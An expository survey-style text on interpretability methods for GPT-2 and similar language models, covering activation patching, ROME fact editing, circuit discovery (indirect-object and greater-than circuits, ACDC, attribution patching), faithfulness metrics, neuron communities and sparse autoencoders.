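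The choice of measure also affects the result. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, so probabilities exaggerate the effect of components that act when the token's probability is in the middle of its range. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences most, but these can also mislead. In the example above, a swap that broke the model and made " Paris" and " Rome" equally likely would raise the difference from −1.0 to 0, for an effect of 0.25. Checking the two logits separately exposes this.

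### Restoring and corrupting an activation

The experiment above restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. Researchers call this denoising, and it tests whether the activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. In noising, they put a corrupted activation into a clean run and see whether the model still answers correctly, which tests whether the clean activation is necessary to keep the behaviour.

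The two can give opposite results. Imagine that a correct answer depends on two components, A and B:

| How the model uses A and B | Restore only A in a corrupted run | Corrupt only A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
| Either one is enough | The answer returns | No effect, because B still works |

Restoring activations alone would miss A in the first case, and corrupting them alone would miss it in the second. The second case is realistic because GPT-2 has backup heads that partly take over when others fail.

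Restoring a late component also restores the results of earlier ones. In Heimersheim and Nanda's invented example, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of " Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back " Prize", because that output already reflects what the head did in the clean run. Restoring the head alone has no effect if "Peace" is still corrupted, but this doesn't mean that the neuron produces " Prize" without the head.

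### Causal tracing and fact editing in GPT-2 XL

The best-known use of this method on GPT-2 is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which studies where the model recalls facts. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the right answer is " Seattle". In a procedure they called causal tracing, they added random noise to the embeddings of each subject's tokens, then restored clean activations one location at a time.

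The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. The researchers expected strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, but the effect in the middle layers at the subject was new. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

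Meng and colleagues also restored early residual stream vectors while holding the MLPs at the subject's last token at their corrupted values. The early vectors then lost their effect. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead made much less difference. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The random noise is a weakness of the design. Heimersheim and Nanda cite evidence that the model can still give the correct answer with slightly less noise.

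#### How ROME rewrites a fact

To test the conclusion, Meng and colleagues changed facts in the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the output matrix of one MLP layer as a key-value memory. The key k* is the layer's 6,400 neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 random openings. The value v* is an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer. They find it by optimisation, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a". The edit is

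W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − W k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

Here W is W_out, arranged to multiply a column of activations, and C measures which neurons tend to be active together in Wikipedia text. W_new k* equals v* exactly because the denominator cancels. For any other key, the output moves along Λ by an amount that depends on the key's overlap with C⁻¹k*. This update keeps the total disturbance to other keys as small as possible.

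The team tested the edits on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. A good edit has to work for reworded prompts and leave similar subjects alone:

| Method | New answer beats old one | Same, with rewording | Similar subjects keep their true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
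| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician". The model placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy both before and after the edit. An edit works in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change what it names as Seattle's landmark. Edits generalised best around layer 18, within the region that tracing had identified, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

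### Where a fact is traced and where it can be edited

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked that inference fact by fact instead of on average. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts it knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect and the success of a ROME edit at each of several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest.

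The best layer to edit did not depend on where tracing had located the particular fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME's scores left little variation to explain, averaging 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. But the result also held for reworded prompts, similar subjects, other editing methods and GPT-2 XL. Tracing predicted edit success slightly better when the researchers made the editing task resemble tracing by adding noise to the subject, but still explained only another 3% of the variance.

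Hase and colleagues still see value in tracing. They think it shows where the model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can override that information. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer held the original fact. Some researchers now edit without tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of edits to GPT-2 XL's moral judgements, used the editing software's default layer.

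### Patching a single direction

Swapping a whole MLP output changes many features at once. Researchers who want to isolate one feature can swap only the part of the activation that lies along a direction v of length 1:

patched = x_B + (p_A − p_B) v

Here x_B is the activation being changed, and p_A and p_B are the dot products of v with the activations from prompts A and B. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a way to learn such directions. In the version used here, an optimiser looks for the direction v for which replacing p_B with p_A changes the output as intended.

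Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can pass this test without carrying the information when the model runs normally. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output.

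An input of 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the second activation into the first along the direction halfway between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses a difference in a unit that affects nothing to activate a unit that is normally inactive, so the direction only appears to carry the input.

In GPT-2 small, W_out turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues tested the model on prompts like the one in which Mary gives John a bottle of milk. They patched activations between prompts that listed the two names in opposite orders, trying to make the model prefer the giver's name, and measured how far the logit difference fell.

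Patching the entire MLP in layer 8 raised the difference by 8% instead of lowering it, but patching one learned direction within that MLP lowered it by 46.7%. Removing the part of that direction that W_out ignores, which has no effect on its own, reduced the effect to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed a similar check, where its effect was 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after, so the method does not always fail.

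The illusion could also explain Hase and colleagues' result. Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap along one direction in an MLP is approximately equivalent to a rank-one change to its weights. A ROME edit can then succeed by activating a normally inactive path, even if the layer doesn't store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They showed that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, and argued that the cases in GPT-2 came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues had conceded part of this for the toy network, where rotating the hidden units' axes makes the "illusory" direction the one the network uses to compute its output. A similar rotation in GPT-2 would be less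 natural because it would have to mix activations from different components. The reply gives good reason not to dismiss a direction just because it meets the definition. But a direction with a much larger effect than the MLP that contains it still needs more support than a successful swap.

### Steering by adding a vector

Researchers can also add a vector to an activation to push the model's writing in a chosen direction, which they call steering. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a method for GPT-2 XL that needs no training. The researcher runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and saves the residual stream before a chosen layer. The difference between the two becomes the steering vector, which they add while the model processes a new prompt:

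x_new = x + c (h₊ − h₋)

Subtraction cancels what the two prompts have in common, and c sets the strength. The researchers choose c and the layer by trial and error, and middle layers work best. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) replaces the pair of prompts with two sets of texts, and subtracts the mean activation on a sample of training text from the mean activation on texts with the desired property.

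Even if adding the vector makes GPT-2 write more affectionately, the model may not use this direction when it writes affectionately on its own. The added vector may be longer than any the model normally produces at that point, and it could act through a path that normally doesn't affect the output, as in the patching illusion.

### Sentiment in GPT-2 small

Two recent studies used interventions to test expectations about GPT-2. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) expected early layers to detect the sentiment of single words and middle layers to adjust it for context, for example by reversing the sentiment of "good" in "not good". He swapped activations between contrasting sentences, one layer at a time, and measured the change using a final-layer linear probe that classified sentiment with 95% accuracy.

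As Hatua expected, swaps at sentiment words had the strongest effects in layers 0 to 3, and these effects varied little with the rest of the sentence. Hatua then tested 8,000 sentence pairs covering negation, sarcasm, intensifiers and other kinds of context. No kind of context had its largest effect in layers 4 to 7, where Hatua had expected it. About half had their largest effect in layer 11, the last, and the others in layers 0 to 2. The same three layers, 9 to 11, were the most important for 13 of the 15 kinds, although Hatua had expected different kinds to depend on different layers.

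The evidence for late processing is weaker than the paper suggests. If the swapped activations were residual stream vectors, effects would tend to grow towards layer 11 anyway, because the probe reads the final layer and the model has few layers left to undo a late swap. Middle layers still accounted for 39% of the total effect, compared with 46% for late layers. Hatua also counts a further hypothesis as rejected, but the paper states it in two opposite ways, as effects being concentrated in particular layers and as effects being spread across layers. The results roughly fit the first version. The experiment also measured the probe's answer rather than the text GPT-2 would write.

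### Narrative in three models

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked for components that help models process stories. They scored each text's narrativity from 1 to 5 by averaging its scores for three qualities from literary theory: agency (characters who act and experience), the sequencing of events, and world building. They selected heads, neurons and sparse autoencoder features whose average activity rose with narrativity across 13,530 passages. They then set each selected group to zero and measured the rise in prediction loss on 394 other passages that people had rated.

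This table gives the correlation between narrativity and the rise in loss for GPT-2 small, with random groups of the same size for comparison:

| Ablated group | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 attention heads | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| 2,534 neurons | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| 695 sparse autoencoder features | 0.83 | 0.01 |

The two heads were more active on stories, but removing them did no more damage to stories than to other texts. Removing the neurons or features did more damage to stories, but part of that result may come from zero ablation itself. Liu and colleagues chose components that are more active on stories, so setting them to zero changes the model more on stories, and random groups do not control for this. Mean ablation, or random groups with similar activity, would be a stricter test.

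GPT-2 small could not write coherently enough for the next experiment, so the team used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the selected features lowered the narrativity of the models' writing by 1.0 to 1.9 points, depending on the model and the quality, while removing random features lowered it by less than 0.5. Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about a cyclist who swerved to avoid a car. Without the agency features, it began to explain how to repair a bicycle.

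The three qualities did not correspond to three separate mechanisms. The team had assigned each feature to the quality its activity tracked most closely, but in both models, removing the agency features damaged event sequencing more than removing the event features did. Removing the agency features also lowered world building by about 1.6 points in both models, while removing the world-building features lowered it by 0.77 points in Gemma and 0.44 in Llama. The world-building groups were nearly as large as the agency groups, so the number of features removed does not explain the difference.

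## Assembling attention heads and neurons into a circuit

Activation patching can show that a head affects GPT-2's answer, but not which other components it works with. To explain a whole behaviour, researchers look for the circuit behind it and work out what each part passes on. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced the most studied circuit, which performs a task called indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

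Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to continue with " Mary". Three steps are enough to solve this task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. The correct name's average probability was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which used its own prompts, reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model.

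### Path patching

When a researcher swaps a head's output, every later component receives the changed vector. The logit of " Mary" might then fall because the head's original output raised it directly, or because a later head now attends to the wrong word. Path patching separates these routes by changing only what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver.

It needs a second prompt with the same template and three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer. The procedure has five steps:

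1. Run GPT-2 on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, taking the sender's output from the three-name prompt and holding every other head at its original output. Let the MLPs recompute.
3. Save the input that the receiver gets in this run, such as the query of a later head.
4. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver's input replaced by the saved one. Let everything after it run normally.
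5. Measure how far the logit difference has changed.

Because step 2 holds the other heads fixed, the sender can affect the receiver only directly or through MLPs. If the receiver is the final residual stream, path patching measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. For example, if swapping a head's whole output lowers the logit difference by 3, path patching might show that 1 comes from the head's direct route to the logits and 2 from its influence on a later head's query.

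Wang and colleagues used the method to work backwards towards the input. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on.

### The 26 heads and what they pass on

The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from 0. "S" stands for the subject of the sentence, John.

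| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | " went" | First " John" | That " John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second " John" | First " John" | Where " John" occurred earlier |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second " John" | " went" | Where " John" occurred earlier |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | " to" | Second " John" | A signal to avoid " John" |
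| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | " to" | " Mary" | A higher logit for " Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | " to" | " Mary" | A lower logit for " Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | " to" | Varies | Little, unless the name movers are missing |

Earlier research had identified induction heads. After a sequence "A B … A", they attend to the B that followed the first A and raise its logit. They rely on previous-token heads, which record at B that A came before it. In the name circuit, the induction heads attend to " went" in the same way, but later heads use their output to locate the first " John".

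The S-inhibition heads carry this information from the second " John" to the final " to", where they add it to the queries of the name movers. The name movers then attend less to " John" and more to " Mary", and copy " Mary" to the output.

Each role needed separate evidence. The name movers put 59% of their attention on the correct name on average, but that does not prove that they copy it. Wang and colleagues therefore took the residual stream at various names and calculated what each head would write if it attended only to that name. For the name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lowered the logit of the name they attended to just as reliably. The team guessed that these negative heads make the model less confident, which would reduce the penalty when it is wrong.

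The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from a particular name or a particular position. To separate the two effects, the team replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered prompts. The logit difference was originally 3.55. It fell to 2.45 when the outputs held information about an unrelated name but the correct position, and to −0.99 when they held the correct name but Mary's position. With both reversed, it was −3.16, so the logit for " John" exceeded the logit for " Mary" by almost as much as it had originally fallen short. Position had the larger effect, so the heads mostly pass on a word's position rather than the word itself.

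If GPT-2 finds the answer by avoiding a repeated name, it should also make more errors when both names are repeated. The team tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model rated the wrong name more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. The team acknowledges that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, but the control with John makes it unlikely that merely adding a sentence caused the errors.

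### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference and F(C) the circuit's. To calculate F(C), they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. The circuit includes each of its heads only at certain token positions, so they also replaced that head's output at all other positions.

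Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, where F(M) and F(C) are the logit differences of the model and the circuit. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. All the MLPs kept running, so this result does not mean that the 26 heads can do the task alone. Replacing every MLP output after the first layer with an average lowered the logit difference to −1.1, and replacing only the first layer's MLP output had a similar effect.

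A high faithfulness score can hide missing parts. If a model contains two separate mechanisms that each solve the task, either one is faithful on its own. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar after the same damage:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of the circuit's heads

There are far too many sets to test them all. The circuit did well when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for sets that would make it fail, they found one with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete in some way, but the sets mixed heads from different classes, so the team learned little from them about what was missing.

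Minimality requires that every head in the circuit be needed. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal that head's contribution. With the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing head 8.10 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Some backup heads barely passed, with an effect of about 0.04.

Two further results show that faithfulness alone is weak evidence for a circuit, because a circuit can score close to 100% by omitting parts with opposing effects. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Removing only the negative heads from the larger circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, or 114% of the model's.

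### Self-repair

The team discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once. The name movers had contributed most to the correct answer, yet the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads changed their behaviour. Eight heads that had contributed little began to promote the correct name, and negative head 10.7 switched from lowering that name's logit to raising it.

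Ablation can understate what a component normally does because later components compensate for its removal, which is called self-repair. Suppose a head directly contributes 2.0 to a logit difference, but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.5 because later components make up the other 1.5. A researcher who relied on ablation would rank this head below one that contributes 1.0 and has no backup. Direct logit attribution gives the head's normal contribution, so comparing it with the ablation result reveals the repair.

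The mechanism of self-repair is partly understood in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads. These heads lower the logits of names that earlier heads have promoted, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are removed. The backup heads work differently. Wang and colleagues suspected that both redundancy and repair came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but did not test this.

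Self-repair also occurs outside sentences about two names. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect, and removing one usually still changed the logits slightly.

### The greater-than circuit and its MLPs

The name circuit consists of attention heads because it mainly moves information between words. Comparing two numbers also requires a calculation once the information has arrived. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. On average, the model assigned 81.7 percentage points more probability to valid endings than to invalid ones.

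For path patching, they replaced the starting year's last two digits with "01". The largest direct effects came from the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and from head 9.1. The MLPs depend on heads in layers 5 to 9, which attend to the "32" and copy it to the end of the prompt. Two of these heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the name circuit. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 then raise the logits of numbers above 32, while the MLP in layer 11 mainly raises the logits of roughly the next 50 years. The MLP in layer 8 affects the output mostly through the later MLPs.

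When everything outside the circuit received the "01" input, the probability gap was still 72.7 points, about 89% of the original. When the circuit received the "01" input and everything else received the normal input, the gap fell to −36.6 points.

Hanna and colleagues also looked inside the MLP in layer 10. Most of its 3,072 neurons barely mattered, and no single neuron could make the comparison, because a neuron's activation only scales one fixed output vector. A neuron that boosts the 60s does so whether the war began in 1732 or 1771. But different neurons are active for different starting years, and the summed output of the ten most important ones roughly boosted the years after the starting year.

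GPT-2 uses the same circuit for other rising quantities, such as price ranges, but it sometimes also uses it where it should not. Given a war that "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it still predicts a number larger than 32. Hanna and colleagues could not tell whether the MLPs represent the order of numbers in a general way or have memorised which years follow which.

### Testing every connection automatically

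Finding these circuits by hand took many rounds of patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. ACDC treats the model as a graph in which every head and MLP connects to each later one that can read its output. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections at the level of detail they used.

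ACDC starts from the logits and works backwards. At each connection, it replaces the value passed along with the one from a corrupted prompt and compares the output probabilities with the full model's. It removes the connection permanently if

D(M, C without the connection) − D(M, C) < τ

Here C is the remaining graph, D is the KL divergence (a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, zero if they are identical), and τ is a threshold the researcher chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On the greater-than task, one run kept 68 connections, all of which Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, and recovered all five types of component in their circuit.

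The method's main drawback is that it needs a separate run of the model for each connection, so GPT-2 small needs about 32,000 runs over the whole set of prompts. The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so the method takes a lot of compute on large models.

ACDC also makes systematic errors. With the logit difference as its measure, it missed the negative name movers, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very low thresholds. Its results also depended on the corrupted prompts and, in one case, on the order in which it tested connections. Order could matter, for example, when connections are redundant. If either of two connections is enough, the algorithm can discard the one it tests first and must then keep the other.

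### Estimating all the effects from gradients

Attribution patching avoids the separate runs. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the difference between the corrupted and clean values estimates the effect of the full swap:

estimated effect = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the value passed along a connection and L is the measure of success, such as the logit difference. Two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates all the gradients, are enough to estimate the effect of every connection in the model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied this method to connections and kept those with the largest estimates.

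The estimate assumes that the effect grows linearly with the change in activation. If an activation moves from 0 to 3 and the logit difference at first rises by 1 per unit, the estimated effect is 3. If the rise stops halfway, the true effect is 1.5. Syed and colleagues compared estimates with real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. The method also fails if L is the KL divergence from the clean run. This divergence is at its minimum before any change, so its gradient is zero and so is every estimate.

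Despite these errors, attribution patching matched human-made circuits more closely than ACDC did on two of three tasks. It only has to rank connections roughly correctly to choose which ones to keep. Human-made circuits are an imperfect standard, however, since they can contain unnecessary connections and omit important ones. Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest. This combination worked better than attribution patching alone on the Python task.

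Later methods are meant to correct for the curve. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes one that combines gradients from several points between the clean and corrupted values. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes.

### How the ablation changes the score

Faithfulness scores from different studies are hard to compare. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined seven earlier studies, including those of the two circuits above, and found that no two had used the same procedure. Researchers choose the replacement value, the token positions, whether to replace a whole component or a single connection, and whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one. Miller and colleagues tested variations on published circuits and found that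 seemingly minor choices could change the scores greatly.

Wang and colleagues described the name circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole heads. Any two heads in the circuit could therefore still influence each other, even where the paper's diagram shows no connection between them. A stricter test is to replace every connection that is missing from the diagram.

The replacement value also matters. An average over three-name prompts still gives later heads the information that a name belongs at the end of the sentence, so the circuit only has to determine which name. With zeros, the circuit would have to supply that information as well. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. The name circuit's 87% therefore measures how well it chooses between two names when much of the other information the model needs is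 still in place.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, deals with this by fixing the models, tasks and corrupted prompts. One part compares methods for finding circuits. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, or a ranking of components from which to build them. Its score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, which rewards finding the important components early and avoids judging methods at one arbitrary size. The other part tests whether methods can locate an intermediate quantity in an algorithm, such as the position of the repeated name.

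Attribution methods and mask optimisation did best at finding circuits. Mask optimisation learns a switch for each component while penalising the number left on. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports gains in a follow-up competition from combining several methods and from discarding components whose effects were unstable. The scores are comparable because everyone uses the same corrupted prompts, but a different set of prompts could favour different circuits.

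The benchmark also does not test whether anyone understands the circuit. A ranking of heads could score well without showing that some heads pass on a position and others copy a name. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that explaining what the heads do still depends largely on people, and proposes a benchmark for AI agents that attempt it.

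### Circuits and communities of neurons

Most early circuits in language models used heads and whole MLP layers, partly because single neurons seemed too polysemantic to be useful parts. Work in 2026 has returned to neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 study of subject-verb agreement by Arora and colleagues. In that study, circuits of ordinary neurons were about as small and faithful as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. This weakens one practical argument for replacing neurons with learned features, at least for a simple grammatical task.

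Arora and colleagues began with chosen tasks. Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, instead searched for groups of neurons that work together on ordinary text. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small, and ten million prompts. For each prompt, they estimated every neuron's influence on the most likely next token:

influence of neuron j = |h_j · ∂ log p / ∂h_j|

Here h_j is the neuron's activation and p is the token's probability. This is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value. They kept the top five neurons in each of 30 layers and linked neurons that appeared together much more often than expected from their individual frequencies. They then used a standard algorithm to divide the network of links into communities of up to 128 neurons.

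The team tested the communities on another ten million prompts. Setting a community's neurons to zero had to change the prediction substantially. Setting the other MLP neurons in the same layers to zero had to leave it largely intact, although the team exempted a few that are influential on a large share of prompts. Setting those layers to zero without keeping the community also had to change the prediction, to rule out layers that do not matter.

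After "an", one community of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel. Removing the six neurons changed the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". On random prompts ending in "an", removing them caused a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four of the generally influential neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, caused a divergence of 0.053. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed them all.

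Other communities select "is" or "are" after "there", close brackets, or add numbers. But only 10.3% of the test prompts had a community that accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, and only 3.3% had one that did so for twelve or more. The criterion is generous, since a prompt counts if any community passes on any subset of its layers, and the attention heads keep running. Small, reusable groups of neurons clearly exist, but those found so far explain only part of the computation on a minority of prompts.

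### Which circuits survive in DistilGPT-2

DistilGPT-2 has six layers instead of GPT-2 small's twelve. Its developers initialized it with every other layer of GPT-2 and trained it to imitate the larger model's output probabilities. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) asked whether the name and greater-than circuits had survived.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT-2 |
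|---|---|---|
| Correct name preferred | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Logit difference between the names | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Accuracy on the greater-than task | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Probability of a later year | 0.855 | 0.750 |

On the name task, DistilGPT-2 did worse than guessing. It may favour the name that occurs more often, though Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not test this. None of its heads attended to the correct name the way the name movers do. On the greater-than task, it did nearly as well as GPT-2, but its largest direct contributions came from layer 4 rather than layer 9, as in GPT-2. Its head 4.1 had attention patterns much like those of GPT-2's head 9.1, with an average correlation of 0.945.

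Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives distillation if its essential steps fit into the smaller model's depth. The evidence for this is weak. The longest chain in the name circuit has four heads in sequence (previous-token, induction, S-inhibition and name mover), which could fit into six layers. The greater-than circuit also depends on GPT-2's late layers, yet DistilGPT-2 does the task another way. A simpler possibility is that training rewarded one behaviour more than the other.

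It is also unclear how much of the greater-than circuit survived. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call 9.1 a comparison head, but according to Hanna and colleagues, the heads pass on the starting year and the MLPs do the comparing. If so, similar attention patterns would show that both models look up the year in the same way, but the comparison itself could still differ. Attention patterns can also mislead. On the name task, one head in DistilGPT-2 had a correlation of 0.78 with a GPT-2 head but did not do the same job. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they have not yet traced the causal path from the starting year to the output.

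## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

Heads and neurons are components of GPT-2's architecture, but a feature may be a direction that spans many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to express an activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary vector is a candidate feature. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels, so it can find features that nobody thought to look for.

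### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature activations z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

In GPT-2 small's residual stream, x has 768 numbers. A widely used set of dictionaries for the model has 24,576 features per layer, 32 times as many. Each feature has a row in W_enc, which determines how active it is, and a column in W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The vector b_pre is a learned constant that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. For one layer, the two matrices contain about 37.7 million weights, or 30% of GPT-2 small's parameter count.

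The usual training loss for this design has two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The sparse autoencoder's training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the feature activations. The second term pushes most feature activations to zero, but it also makes the remaining ones too small. For example, if the model's activation is exactly 5 times one feature's direction and λ is 1, the loss is (5 − z)² + z, where z is that feature's activation. This is lowest at z = 4.5 instead of 5.

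Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this shrinkage with a function called TopK, which keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre))

The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. For the same number of active features, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU. But TopK gives every token exactly k features, even if some need more than others.

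In a toy example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features: "France" points along (1, 0), "capital city" along (0, 1) and "Paris" along (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three vectors, b_pre is zero and k is 1.

| Activation | "France" score | "Capital city" score | "Paris" score | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 × "Paris" = (3, 4) | 0 |
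| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 3 × "France" = (3, 0) | 1 |

The first activation also equals 3 times "France" plus 4 times "capital city", and the model may have built it that way. The SAE still represents it as "Paris", because that takes only one feature. The older loss would also be lower for "Paris", since the total activation is 5 rather than 7. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the more general point that training on reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

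### Choosing a layer, a dictionary size and a sparsity

Each SAE describes activations at one place in the model, so researchers must first choose that place. Gao and colleagues used the residual stream at layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small, and five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features, but not so late that it mainly served to predict the next token.

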